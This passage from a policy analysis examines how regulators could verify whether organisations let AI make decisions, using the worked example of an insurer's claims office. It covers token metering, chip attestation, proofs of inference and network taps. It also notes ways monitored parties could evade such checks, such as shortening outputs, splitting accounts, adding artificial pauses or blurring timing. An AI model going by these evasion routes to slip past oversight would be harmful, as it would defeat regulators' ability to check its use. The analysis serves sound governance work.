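Totals can also grow for reasons that have little to do with delegation. The Decoder argues that Google's total of 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month mostly reflects computing effort, and that token consumption is growing faster than actual use. The total also includes Google's own consumer products. Tunguz quotes the company as saying that customers' direct calls to its models came to 10 billion tokens a minute, or about 430 trillion a month, a third of the total. An analyst told Global Times that making a short drama with AI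 can use far more tokens than drafting an article.

The claims office has the same problem on a smaller scale. If it moved to a model that writes 3,000 tokens of working before each answer, its total would double to 60 million a day without any change in what the staff do. A flood could also double the total by doubling the number of claims. Changing supplier might change the count too, because tokens are measured differently for each model (Fortune, 2026).

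### Calls at night and calls from software

People use AI at predictable times. The June Economic Index found that requests for business correspondence peak slightly between 10 and 11 a.m. and recipe requests at 6 p.m., and that work use falls at weekends. A steady stream of calls at 3 a.m. on a Sunday is therefore good evidence that software is sending them.

The timing of token use is poor evidence of who decides. In arrangement A, the insurer might send the day's files to the model overnight so that the summaries are ready when staff arrive. In arrangement C, the insurer could run everything during office hours if it thought that would look better.

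The gaps between calls might be more useful. At Anthropic, agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a human, according to *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Long, irregular pauses within a piece of work suggest that somebody is reading and replying. But the claims office makes only one call per file, so there are no pauses to measure, and an insurer could program in artificial ones.

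A provider can often see whether a call came through a chat window or through an API, which lets a customer's software use the model directly. In the March Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) says that work sent through its API is far more likely to need no human in the loop. But an insurer would probably use an API for A, B and C alike. Claude Code also splits each job into many small calls, so a programmer who is watching closely can generate a burst of traffic that looks automatic.

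### Tokens per employee

An inspector who knows how many people work in the claims office can estimate how much of the model's output they could have read. The 6 million output tokens come to about 4.5 million words a day, which would take 300 hours to read at 250 words a minute. With fifty staff, that is six hours each, which is possible but leaves little time for opening the files. With four staff, it is 75 hours each per day, so they can't have read most of what the model wrote. Like the 1.2 seconds that Cigna's doctors spent on each denial, this is evidence about how the staff work as well as what the model does.

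Comparing the number of tokens a model generates with the number staff could read can reveal delegation only when the model writes a lot. One person could read 10,000 one-word answers in about 40 minutes, so an organisation that let a model make every decision with a one-word answer would easily pass this check.

Unread output isn't always a decision, since some of it is presumably drafts and intermediate steps that nobody needs to read. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by employees. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Employees responded by building tools to keep track of the agents, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the share of their interactive Claude sessions spent on such "meta-work"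 rose from 10% to 22%. Those sessions also use tokens, so closer supervision can raise the token count.

Token counts leave out decisions that people make among themselves. The median Anthropic employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago, and a decision made in one of those meetings may use no tokens.

### What classifying transcripts adds

Token counts measure volume, and learning more than that requires examining the text. Anthropic (2026) produces the measures in its January Economic Index by asking Claude questions about anonymised transcripts. The index sorts conversations into five types. "Directive" conversations, such as "translate this document", and "feedback loops", in which the user mostly sends back corrections, count as automation. Task iteration, validation and learning count as augmentation, in which the user and the model work together.

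Augmentation and automation are close to even on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Says Most Gen AI Use Still Involves Human Oversight* gives 52% augmentation and 45% automation for November 2025. By February 2026, augmentation was at 53%, according to PPC Land. In the API, by contrast, 77% of business uses showed automation when Anthropic first published the data in September 2025. The March report found that this share had since fallen sharply. PPC Land attributes the fall to a change in how workflows are classified, so it may not mean that businesses took decisions back from the model.

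A classifier would still have difficulty distinguishing arrangements A, B and C in the claims office. It would probably count all three as automation, because the model carries out "Summarise this file", "propose an outcome" and "decide this claim" with no further input. PYMNTS describes augmentation as users reviewing outputs and "making final decisions". A transcript can show the review, but users often make the final decision after the conversation ends.

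Anthropic seems to accept that its records have limits. The June report states that "usage data only carries so much information" and adds a survey. For *Working with AI* (2026), Anthropic's economists conducted 66 interviews with people at 58 companies about how they were adapting. They learned from these interviews that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles around AI. A regulator with only the token counts would have much less information.

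### Staff who inflate their token counts

People change their token use when they know somebody is counting. Amazon wanted more than 80% of its developers to use AI tools every week and tracked consumption on internal leaderboards. In May, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that employees were running the company's AI tool on trivial tasks to climb the rankings. Amazon said the figures didn't count in performance reviews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon employees admit to using AI unnecessarily*. An employee quoted by The Decoder disagreed: "When they track usage it creates perverse incentives".

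A Meta employee built a leaderboard that tracked token use by more than 85,000 colleagues and gave heavy users titles such as "Token Legend". According to People Managing People's *Don't Lose the Plot*, the total passed 60 trillion tokens before the dashboard came down, or about 700 million per employee, and the top user got through 281 billion in one month. In a claims office with fifty staff, each using 600,000 tokens a day, a staff member would take more than three years to reach the Meta average. Some of Meta's engineers were using up tokens on purpose, so the difference doesn't show that they had given up more decisions than the claims staff. Gergely's newsletter for software engineers, *The Pulse*, describes people at Microsoft and Salesforce using up tokens on purpose too.

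IBM's *What is tokenmaxxing?* connects this with Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being useful once it becomes a target, and reports that companies have been moving away from such policies. Under a limit on delegation, organisations would instead have a reason to lower their token counts. An insurer facing fines would have a much stronger reason to do this than Amazon's staff had to inflate their numbers for a place on a leaderboard, and it could easily do so by switching to one-word answers.

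### Metering as a screen

Metering could still help inspectors decide where to look, and it would take little extra work because providers already keep the records for billing. One request to a few large providers could cover thousands of organisations without anyone having to read a customer's medical letters. When New York City struggled to enforce its hiring law, account records might at least have helped it identify some employers to question. If inspectors treat a high reading only as a reason to visit, a false alarm wastes little time.

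Suppose a regulator flags every claims office that uses more than 20 million tokens a day. The table shows how often this rule would mislead the regulator across the offices described so far, plus one where staff pad their usage.

| Office | Tokens a day | Who decides | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, staff read summaries and check files | 30 million | Mostly staff | False alarm |
| B, the reading office | 30 million | Staff | False alarm |
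| B, the signing office | 30 million | AI | Correct flag |
| C | 30 million | AI | Correct flag |
| One-word answers from a short form | 3 million | AI | Missed |
| Staff ask ten questions per file | 240 million | Staff | False alarm |
| Staff decide and pad their usage | Above 20 million | Staff | False alarm |

The screen is right about two of the seven offices. The cases are invented, and several were designed to expose the weaknesses of metering, so this result doesn't predict how often the screen would be right in practice.

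Anthropic's September 2025 figures allow a rougher but less artificial estimate. In a sample of 1,000 business uses through the API and 1,000 conversations on Claude.ai, a screen that flagged all API use would flag about 770 automated uses and 230 that were not automated. It would miss about 500 automated conversations on Claude.ai, or 39% of all the automated uses in the sample.

That estimate greatly overstates the screen's accuracy because it treats every automated use as a delegated decision, when even a request for a summary counts as automated. If the 770 were divided evenly among arrangements like A, B and C, only about 257 would be like C, and nearly three in four flags would be false alarms for a regulator enforcing the benefits rule. Nearly all the cases like C would be among the API uses, because a person normally has to type into a chat window. Visiting flagged offices would therefore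 still be better than choosing at random. The inspector would find a case like C in about 26% of visits, compared with 13% if she picked from all 2,000. These figures assume the even split and equal numbers of API and chat uses, neither of which anyone has measured.

The advantage would probably shrink once companies knew about the screen. They could shorten the model's answers or spread their use over several accounts. The regulator could keep its threshold secret and change it occasionally, but that would not help it detect an insurer that had moved its model to its own server.

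## What on-chip mechanisms and proofs of inference establish

Token counts come from a provider's billing system, so a regulator who relies on them has to trust the provider. Engineers are working on evidence that needs less trust, some from security features inside the chip and some from mathematical proofs that a provider attaches to a model's output.

### Security features in the chip

Secure boot ensures that a chip starts only with its manufacturer's software, but the owner can still run any model on it. The factory writes a small program and the manufacturer's public key, a code for checking digital signatures, into a part of the chip that nobody can change. When the chip powers on, this program loads the next piece of built-in software and checks its signature. If the signature is valid, that software checks the next piece, and so on until the chip is ready. The chip doesn't start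 if any check fails.

Remote attestation lets someone elsewhere find out what a chip has loaded. It usually comes with confidential computing, which keeps a program and its data in protected memory that even the machine's owner can't read. *AViD Workshop 2026*, a page from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes these features as available in modern processors and some AI chips. A check has five steps:

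1. The manufacturer gives each chip a secret key and publishes a certificate for the matching public key.
2. The chip computes a hash of the software as it loads. To cover a model as well, that software hashes the parameters.
3. The verifier sends the chip a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the hashes and the random number with its secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hashes with the ones it expected.

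The random number prevents the owner from replaying an old report. But *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) points out that the verifier still has to trust the manufacturer. Anyone who steals the manufacturer's keys or finds a flaw in its firmware can forge a report. Attestation adds little overhead, though. Song cites measurements on Nvidia's H100 in which confidential computing cut output by 2.9% when the chip served 64 requests at once and by 15.4% when it served one.

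Location checks, which time a chip's signed reply to a server, rely on the same kind of secret key.

A signed workload record would extend attestation from a single moment to a period of time. The chip would log how many operations it performed and the hash of each model it ran. Each entry would include a hash of the previous entry, so deleting one would leave a trace. Shavit's proposal to log hashes of model parameters during training is a design of this kind. For the insurer, such a record might show that an approved model processed 30 million tokens on Tuesday, the same information an accurate meter reading would give.

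Licences would work like prepaid credit. The chip would count down its remaining permitted operations and stop at zero. A regulator would refill the count by signing a message that named the chip and its new allowance. An H100 doing 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second would use up a licence for 10²¹ operations in about 29 days. The regulator could shut down a violator's chips without entering the building by declining to renew their licences.

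| Mechanism | What it establishes | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The chip started with its manufacturer's firmware | In shipping AI chips |
| Remote attestation | Which software, and possibly which model, the chip loaded | In some shipping AI chips |
| Location check by timed signal | The chip is within some distance of a server | Prototype |
| Signed workload record | How much the chip computed, and with which models | Design |
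| Licence | The chip can't compute beyond its allowance | Design |

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act, which would require some kind of location check on exported AI chips. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed sources, that Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed in early December to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century but had not yet passed this one.

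The Chip Security Act requires less than its supporters' speeches about tagging chips suggest. The House committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), accepts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" or timed signals as a security mechanism, and gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that an owner who can predict an audit can move chips before it. According to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026), the committee's version does not require manufacturers to build in location tracking or a remote off switch.

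Accounts differ on whether timed signals are practical. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the act's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, who co-sponsored the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could build the required tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

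The outcome matters little for a limit on delegation. The act covers chips that leave the United States, and a location check shows only where a chip is. An insurer in Ohio could run arrangement C on a chip with a known location.

### Running the computation again

A verifier who doesn't want to rely on a chip's secrets can rerun a random sample of the provider's work and compare the results.

The same model can give different answers to the same question because chips round numbers, so the order of additions affects the result. Suppose a chip kept only three significant digits and had to add 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. Adding from left to right would give 1.00, but adding the two small numbers first would give 0.008 and then 1.01. Real chips keep more digits, but each step of a large model adds thousands of numbers. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) explains that the result changes with the software routine,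 the number of requests the server handles together and the order of the additions. The differences are tiny, but when two candidate words are almost tied, they can change which one the model writes, and everything it writes afterwards may differ too.

One remedy is to force every machine to add numbers in the same order. Song reports that Verde, which does this, slows a single chip by 58% to 98% at one common precision. The AI company Thinking Machines reports a slowdown of only about 5% from its own software, so the size of the slowdown seems to depend heavily on the engineering.

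The verifier can also accept small differences. An ordinary hash changes completely if one digit changes, but the hash in *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) changes only a little when the numbers inside the model change a little. A verifier can then distinguish rounding differences from a different model. By Song's account, these hashes take 258 bytes for every 32 tokens, or about 5 kilobytes for one of the insurer's 600-token answers.

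*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, which describes a design and a plan for a prototype, measures how much a prover could hide in the differences that a verifier accepts. If the rerun gives a token that the prover sent a probability of p, that token can carry roughly this much unexplained information:

log₂(1/p) bits

At p = 0.99, the result is about 0.0145 bits per token. The claims office's 6 million output tokens a day could then carry about 11 kilobytes of hidden data, far too little to smuggle out a newly trained model with billions of parameters.

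To rerun a model, an outsider needs its parameters, the customer's text and the random numbers used to choose words. A customer of a commercial model has neither the parameters nor, usually, the random numbers. The exfiltration design suggests rerunning the model inside a secure enclosure that one side controls, or replacing the rerun with a proof that reveals nothing secret.

### FlashProve

In November 2026, Anthropic released FlashProve, a research prototype that produces proofs of this second kind. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page describes it as progress on zkSNARKs, which are short proofs that anyone can check without interacting with the prover or learning its private data.

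These proofs exploit the fact that checking a calculation can take much less work than doing it. Suppose a prover claims that multiplying two grids of numbers, A and B, gives a third grid, C, and that each has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. Multiplying A by B in the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications. The verifier can instead choose a column r of 1,000 random numbers and check whether:

A(Br) = Cr

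That takes about three million multiplications. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides would agree with a probability below 1 in 10¹⁹ in the 64-bit number system that FlashProve uses. Running a language model consists largely of matrix multiplications like this one. FlashProve's method is more elaborate than this check because it also has to cover the other steps and hide the parameters.

The provider first publishes a commitment, a fingerprint that fixes the model's parameters without revealing them. It then runs the model on a prompt, records the intermediate results and builds a proof that they follow from the prompt and the committed parameters. The customer checks the proof against the commitment.

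Anthropic tested FlashProve on Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion of them active for any one token. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, the commitment took about 39 minutes and served for roughly 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request was about 19 megabytes, and checking it took about 17 seconds on an ordinary processor with 24 threads. Proving took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model, and 94 times at the heaviest load. The baseline was reading a prompt, according to Ticong's *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You*. Models write more slowly than they read, so a comparison with whole conversations would probably give a lower multiple. Even 94 times is a big improvement on VerInf, an earlier system that needed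 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of the same model, according to a statement by Anthropic relayed in Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026).

What FlashProve proves by default is narrow. The provider knows parameters W that match the published commitment, and

F(W, x) = y

where x is the text so far, F is a version of the model that calculates only in whole numbers, and y is the single token that F scores highest as the next one.

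The whole-number version avoids the rounding problem, but companies don't normally serve it. Solberg reports that the whole-number model's top-ranked token differed from the 16-bit model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the disagreements were independent, a 100-token reply would have less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of matching throughout, even at the lower rate (0.932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0009). Ticong reports that Anthropic's researchers compared 192 ordinary replies with the whole-number model's choices, and none matched at every position. A provider that wanted to prove its replies exactly would have to serve the whole-number version. FlashProve can also check every token of a reply under a looser standard, but passing that check doesn't establish how the provider generated the text.

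The customer also has to get the commitment from someone trustworthy, since a dishonest provider could publish a commitment to a cheaper model under the expensive model's name. Anthropic doesn't promise that its paper, machine-checked protocol and running code all match.

Solberg's Sable proves a complete reply from a model that computes in whole numbers, including the random choice of words and the point where the reply stops. Proving a 4,096-token request to a model with 32 billion parameters costs about 6.4 cents. The insurer's files, at 3,000 tokens each, are too long for FlashProve, but Sable could prove the replies for all 10,000 files for about $640 a day. Sable doesn't keep the parameters secret, so it suits only open-weight models.

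Song, an independent researcher unconnected with Anthropic, designed FlashProve-Next to prove the computation that providers actually run, including rounding, by checking a random sample of it. If a provider falsified half the work, each check would have a one-half chance of catching it, so the chance that all 105 checks missed it would be 2⁻¹⁰⁵. Even a provider that tried 2⁶⁴ times would have a negligible chance of passing. However, at the default setting, a provider can falsify just under half of the computation and still pass.

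### A perfect proof in the claims office

If researchers removed all of these limits, the regulator could receive, for every file, a flawless and affordable proof that model M gave output y to input x at time t.

In all three arrangements, x is the same claim file. In A, y is a one-page summary, and in B and C it is a proposed refusal with a draft letter. The insurer can produce a valid proof in each case, because it ran M on the file. B and C differ only in what happens after y leaves the chip, when M, x, y and t are already fixed.

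Probability theory gives the same answer. A regulator who wonders whether the insurer uses C or B should update her opinion by this rule:

odds of C after the proof = odds of C before × P(proof | C) / P(proof | B)

An accurate account of the computation produces a valid proof in either arrangement, so both probabilities are 1 and the odds don't change. If she thought there was one chance in five that the insurer was using C, she should still think so after 10,000 valid proofs. She could tell only arrangement A apart from the others, by its summaries.

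The insurer could extend the chain of proof beyond the chip by running its claims software in protected memory. The software could then attest that it released each letter only after a member of staff pressed "approve". This would expose a plain arrangement C and prevent the insurer from rewriting the log afterwards. But the signing office would pass this check as easily as the reading office, since staff in both press the button.

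The time t would help a little, as review times do. But only the insurer's own systems record when each letter was sent, and the insurer could hold letters back for an hour.

### What a chip can rule out

On-chip mechanisms can verify rules about what the chip itself runs. A regulator could enforce a ban on AI in some task by withholding licences from the relevant chips or accounting for all of their computing time, since a model that never ran can't have made a decision. Proofs of individual outputs can't show that no AI was used, because a proof that one model read a file doesn't rule out another having read it too. Enforcement would also have to cover every machine able to run a model, including an office server with a downloaded one.

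Such a ban would be stricter than the sample rules. A state could keep language models off the computers in its nuclear command posts, and chips without licences might help show that it had. But it would lose the AI help with warning and analysis that the launch rule allows. A benefits agency under a similar ban couldn't use arrangement A, even if its staff read every file.

A chip or a proof can also establish that only approved models ran. ENTER.CO's *FlashProve* describes a regulator demanding this without seeing the provider's parameters or hardware. This could help with the research ceiling. If a laboratory's chips could run only models too weak to lead research, AI couldn't be leading the laboratory's research, although the regulator would have to keep testing whether the approved models were still too weak. The method wouldn't work for insurance, because models good enough to decide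 claims are already in ordinary use.

Knowing which model the claims office uses would still help a regulator who tested the office with invented claims that M wrongly recommends refusing. If each refusal came with a proof of inference, she would know that the office was still using M when her claims arrived, so any recommendation that nobody read would lead to a refusal.

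## What data-centre inspection can see

A proof of inference accompanies a single answer, but a verifier can also examine the data centre itself. Methods range from studying satellite photographs to reading the text that enters and leaves the models. The more closely the verifier looks, the more privacy the inspected party loses.

### Satellite images and power draw

A satellite can find a large data centre by its size, cooling equipment and power lines. Arms control treaties call satellites and the other surveillance tools that a state runs for itself "national technical means". *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, reviews 99 verification mechanisms from 33 treaties. All ten clauses that banned interference with such surveillance came from treaties between two states. Andersson Sundén and colleagues expect governments to keep control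 of some AI monitoring too. They propose a treaty organisation that would continuously monitor power-grid data and chip exports and send inspectors when the figures looked unusual.

Power draw, unlike a photograph, shows the rhythm of training that Kimpson, Baker and Graham looked for in their simulations. Naci Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes a related experiment in which Hausenloy and Li gave a language model readings of power, memory use, clock speed and temperature. The language model used these to classify the work as training or inference and to estimate the size of the model being run. This would help a government enforce a pause on training.

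Data-centre inspection would do very little to verify the benefits rule. In Cankaya's example, a fleet of 200,000 chips running a very large model would answer about 170 million requests a day, or 850 per chip. At that rate, the insurer's 10,000 files would occupy about twelve chips. If each chip draws 700 watts, those twelve would draw roughly 8 kilowatts of the fleet's 140 megawatts. Even a perfect meter on them would give the same reading in arrangements B and C.

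Inspectors can learn almost as little from power use about whether a laboratory is keeping to the research ceiling. If a laboratory's inference load doubled, it might have gained customers or put more AI agents to work on its research.

### Inspectors in the building

Without special tools, an inspector on site can't find out what the chips are computing. Cankaya's draft therefore limits inspectors to guarding the monitoring equipment, making sure that engineers wired it correctly, and tracking who enters the building and which devices they touch. Inspectors would not have to judge whether somebody had tampered with the inside of a chip, a task Cankaya considers close to impossible between rival states.

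A data-centre inspector is also in the wrong place to check a limit on delegation. The people she meets there replace drives and repair cooling systems. The insurer's staff work elsewhere, perhaps in another country, so she could spend a month at the data centre without meeting anyone who had ever refused a claim.

Recruiting inspectors could also be difficult. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the pay of international nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. The chemical weapons inspectorate also limits staff to seven years, so it keeps losing experienced people. An inspectorate checking limits on delegation might recruit more easily, since it would need people who understand claims offices at least as much as people who understand chips.

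Satellites and human inspectors are nonetheless the methods available. In December 2026, David (in Somerville) expected that a treaty to pause training would have to rely on them if signed then.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable. Cankaya argues in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that engineers could fit taps to the external or internal links of any existing AI data centre. The simplest kind fuses the glass cores of two optical fibres, so part of the light passes from one into the other. Both sides can inspect this kind under a microscope because it contains no electronics.

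Businesses already use taps. According to Cankaya's draft, Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, used 60 devices in Frankfurt to capture and time-stamp trading traffic, and roughly 100 American telecoms providers have such equipment for legally authorised wiretaps. These businesses trust their own equipment, but in an agreement between rival states, the verifier would suspect the data centre's owner of cheating, and the owner would suspect the verifier of using the taps to spy.

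Cankaya's design tries to satisfy both:

1. A tap sits on the link through which prompts enter and answers leave a group of a few hundred chips. It computes a hash of each stretch of traffic and sends the verifier only the hashes.
2. The owner keeps the traffic. It computes the same hashes, to make sure the tap sent nothing else, and writes a list of what each stretch contains.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the traffic behind them.
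4. The owner feeds that traffic into a sealed group of computers inside its own site. It trusts one set of these machines, the verifier trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. Each set compares the traffic with the hashes, reruns the model and screens the text against the agreed rules.
5. The machines release a verdict only if they agree. If they find nothing wrong, the verifier learns little more than which stretches passed.

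An owner that can't produce traffic matching a hash fails the check. If a rerun gives a different answer, inspectors investigate, because the cause could be a technical fault. To allow an exact rerun of inference, the owner would have to log only one extra number per step, the count of requests the chips processed together, because the hardware and software settings stay fixed. A commenter on the draft doubted that operators could keep a whole software system that predictable. After Cankaya replied, the commenter conceded the point for inference but not for training.

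Amodo is doing much of the engineering. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026), published in TIME, covers the small group of engineers working on such technology. According to Cankaya, Amodo has compared types of tap and is testing whether splitting the light still works at the speeds of the fastest links inside a data centre. It has also run early experiments on wiping memory, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments to confirm that nothing else is stored there. Cankaya estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of chips and hours for its drives.

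Cankaya's target is for the whole system to cost less than 10% of the price of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to install. Nobody has built it yet. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates that developing a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small engineering team for a few months. The field is small. About 40 people attended the workshop that Cankaya, in *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector*, calls the first of its kind on verifying AI treaties. Just over 100 attended the *AViD Workshop 2026*, which covered a broader range of evidence.

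The hashes alone don't show who decides, since they don't even reveal whether a stretch of traffic was a refusal or a software update. But they do prevent the provider and the insurer from later replacing what the model wrote about a claim with something more convenient.

### Reading the text

A verifier whose machines can read the traffic can learn much more about delegation. A token meter would have flagged the office where staff ask the model ten questions about each file as a heavy user, but this verifier could clear it. The record would contain the staff's questions, and in some files it might also show the model withdrawing its proposal after a staff member mentions a plumber's letter.

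A regulator could also compare the model's proposals with the letters sent to customers. Customers hold the letters and the hashes protect the proposals, so the insurer's log would no longer be the only evidence of how often staff followed the model. The comparison still couldn't distinguish the reading office from the signing office, because staff in both agree with the model equally often.

Token-level records give the strongest evidence when the model acts for itself. Suppose the insurer gives an AI agent a tool called "refuse_claim", which closes a claim and posts the letter. The agent's call to the tool and the tool's reply both cross the tapped link. If the agent reads claim 4471, calls the tool twelve seconds later and receives "claim closed, letter sent" a third of a second after that, no person could have approved the refusal in between. These records are direct evidence of arrangement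 C, which neither a token count nor a proof of inference would provide.

| What the record shows | What it suggests about the claim |
|---|---|
| The model calls the tool, which confirms the refusal within a second | Almost certainly nobody approved it |
| The model calls the tool, which confirms the refusal 40 seconds later | Somebody may have approved it, or the tool was slow |
| Someone raises a missing document, and the model changes its proposal | A person probably took part |
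| The model writes a proposed refusal, and the record ends | Either B or C |

The verifier needs the timing because the text can omit a person's involvement or falsely suggest it. In programs such as Claude Code, a request for permission appears on the user's screen after the model has called a tool, so a person can approve an action without adding a message to the conversation. Software can send messages that look like a user's. The verifier also has to know what the tool does, since a tool called "refuse_claim" might only put the file in a queue for staff.

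Cankaya's design deliberately blurs the timing. A dishonest tap could leak secrets by varying when it sends its hashes, so the owner's equipment may forward them in batches or at random intervals. If a batch covered several seconds, the verifier couldn't tell a delay of a third of a second from the time a person needs to click a button. It could ask for the owner's time records, but then it would have to trust them. High volumes would still be visible. An agent that closed 10,000 claims between midnight and six in the morning would have spent about two seconds on each, and four people on a night shift could not have read those files.

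One of Cankaya's sample treaty rules is close to a limit on delegation. It would ban states from developing frontier models that reason in a form people can't read, putting such models in charge of high-stakes decisions, or letting them act on the world through tools. Reruns could show whether a model reasons in readable text, and the traffic could show whether it used tools. Establishing whether it was "in charge" would take more evidence, because a model with no tools can still write advice that everybody follows.

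Cankaya considers the use of approved models for forbidden purposes the hardest violation to detect, and reasons that a system able to catch it could also catch unapproved models and secret training. Arrangement C is a difficult violation of this kind because the text of a refusal does not reveal what the model is being used for. The text may reveal the purpose in the draft's examples of forbidden uses, which include covert influence campaigns, fraud, and helping unapproved users with work related to weapons of mass destruction.

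To screen for forbidden uses, Cankaya suggests "inspector agents", language models that read the sampled text. The draft does not specify their software or criteria. Commenters worried about false alarms. If an inspector agent read 10,000 permitted answers a day and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would raise about ten false alarms a day, and the parties might get used to ignoring them. Cankaya accepts that the parties would need an agreed way to tell an error from cheating and has not yet specified one. When checking limits on delegation, a flagged refusal would prove little anyway until somebody had visited the insurer.

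### Where the record stops

The tap can't record what happens to the model's answer after it leaves the data centre for the insurer's software. In arrangement B, the staff member reads the proposal, opens the file and may change the outcome on the insurer's own system, and none of that crosses the provider's network. Tool calls are an exception because they send a result back, but the insurer can do without them.

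The record may also be missing. Some business customers have contracts under which the provider stores none of their prompts or answers, which suits hospitals and law firms. Cankaya's system needs the owner to keep the traffic, or be able to reproduce it, for as long as the verifier might ask for it. Storage is a minor problem. A day's 170 million requests, at 3,000 tokens each and about four bytes a token, come to some 2 terabytes of text, which fits on one ordinary disk. Cankaya's cost estimate for taps allows for total traffic up to a hundred times larger than the requests and answers, or around 200 terabytes a day. The contracts are a harder problem. A government could override the contracts by law, but some of those customers chose the provider because it kept nothing, and they might move to a model on their own machines, where there is no tap.

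Many firms also share a site, and the tap records their traffic as one stream, so a random sample would seldom include the claims office. Random samples work well for Cankaya's purpose, because 3,000 clean checks give 95% confidence that no more than 0.1% of the requests broke the rules. But 0.1% of 170 million is 170,000 requests, enough for seventeen claims offices. To inspect one insurer, a regulator would need the provider to mark that insurer's traffic and hand over all of it. The power to single out one customer's text goes much further than the right to draw a random sample, and other customers might reasonably fear it.

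### The confidentiality price

The passages that show most about who decides are the inspected party's deliberations, in which people doubt the model, argue with it and change their minds. In the claims office, these would include customers' medical letters and the staff's frank opinions on whether a claim would stand up in court. In a laboratory, they would include research plans that competitors would pay for. In a nuclear command post, they might reveal which warnings the commanders take seriously and what would make them act.

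Cankaya proposes letting machines read the text and release only a verdict. An old precedent is CIVET, a system for checking nuclear warheads that analyses radiation readings and gives inspectors only a yes or no. The draft also cites a protocol called Agentic Witnessing, in which a language model reads private files and may answer only true, false, unsure or error. A regulator could use something similar to get a one-word answer on whether a staff member had written anything between the model's proposal and the refusal.

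This reduces the loss of secrecy, but it creates a problem for a rule about delegation. If the AI system releases only a verdict, nobody at the regulator has read the evidence, so the regulator has itself delegated a decision to AI. To contest the finding, an insurer would also need its own staff to open the files and show them to a court, which would give up much of the secrecy.

At the most sensitive sites, even a one-word answer may reveal too much. If the verifier asked whether an AI system had issued an order in a launch exercise, the permitted answer would itself be a military secret. Cankaya notes that the sealed computers need stricter protection than the servers they check, because they handle secrets on equipment the verifier controls, and a leak of a few bits could matter.

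RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) sets out a design for sites that protect trained models and the data they process from the most capable foreign states. The sites would have few outside connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security and emergency response, and says that builders could start with proven technology. Fixed software might make it easier to confirm which model a site runs. But a government that put its command systems in such a site would do so to keep out rivals' equipment, which includes the tap in Cankaya's design.

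An insurance regulator has an easier task, since in many countries it can already demand a company's files. A regulator with the legal power to read what the model wrote can probably also get the insurer's approval logs, staffing records and internal messages. These would show what happened after the answer left the data centre, without exposing text from the data centre's other customers.

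## How falling inference costs affect compute thresholds for delegation

A government could try to limit delegation without reading anyone's text by capping the compute an organisation uses for inference. It could check the cap fairly well by counting chips and metering power. But the cap would limit delegation only if delegating a decision took a lot of compute, and if that amount stayed roughly the same from year to year.

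### The compute behind one decision

As a rule of thumb, a language model does about 2 FLOP (one multiplication and one addition) per active parameter each time it reads or writes a token. Llama 4 Maverick, the model Anthropic used to test FlashProve, has about 17 billion active parameters, so it needs:

2 × 17 billion = 3.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token

The claims office uses 30 million tokens a day, which comes to about 10¹⁸ FLOP. A chip with an H100's peak rate might average a fifth of that peak on inference, or 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, which comes to about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP a day. The office would therefore keep one chip busy for 6% of the day, or about half a second per claim.

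These figures are rough because the rule ignores the extra work that long texts require, and a chip that is writing text often has to wait for data from its memory. FLOP alone is therefore a poor guide to how much inference a chip can do. A November 2026 report listed in *Our latest work* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, compares chips by their memory and the links between them as well as by FLOP. But even at a tenth of the assumed speed, the claims office wouldn't fill one chip, though it would need about twelve with the very large model in Naci Cankaya's example.

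Baker et al. want to oversee thousands of chips running for months. A thousand chips running Maverick could decide about 170 million claims a day, or one for every two Americans. The claims office would need roughly 270,000 years to use 10²⁶ FLOP, the size of the training run in the chip-accounting example.

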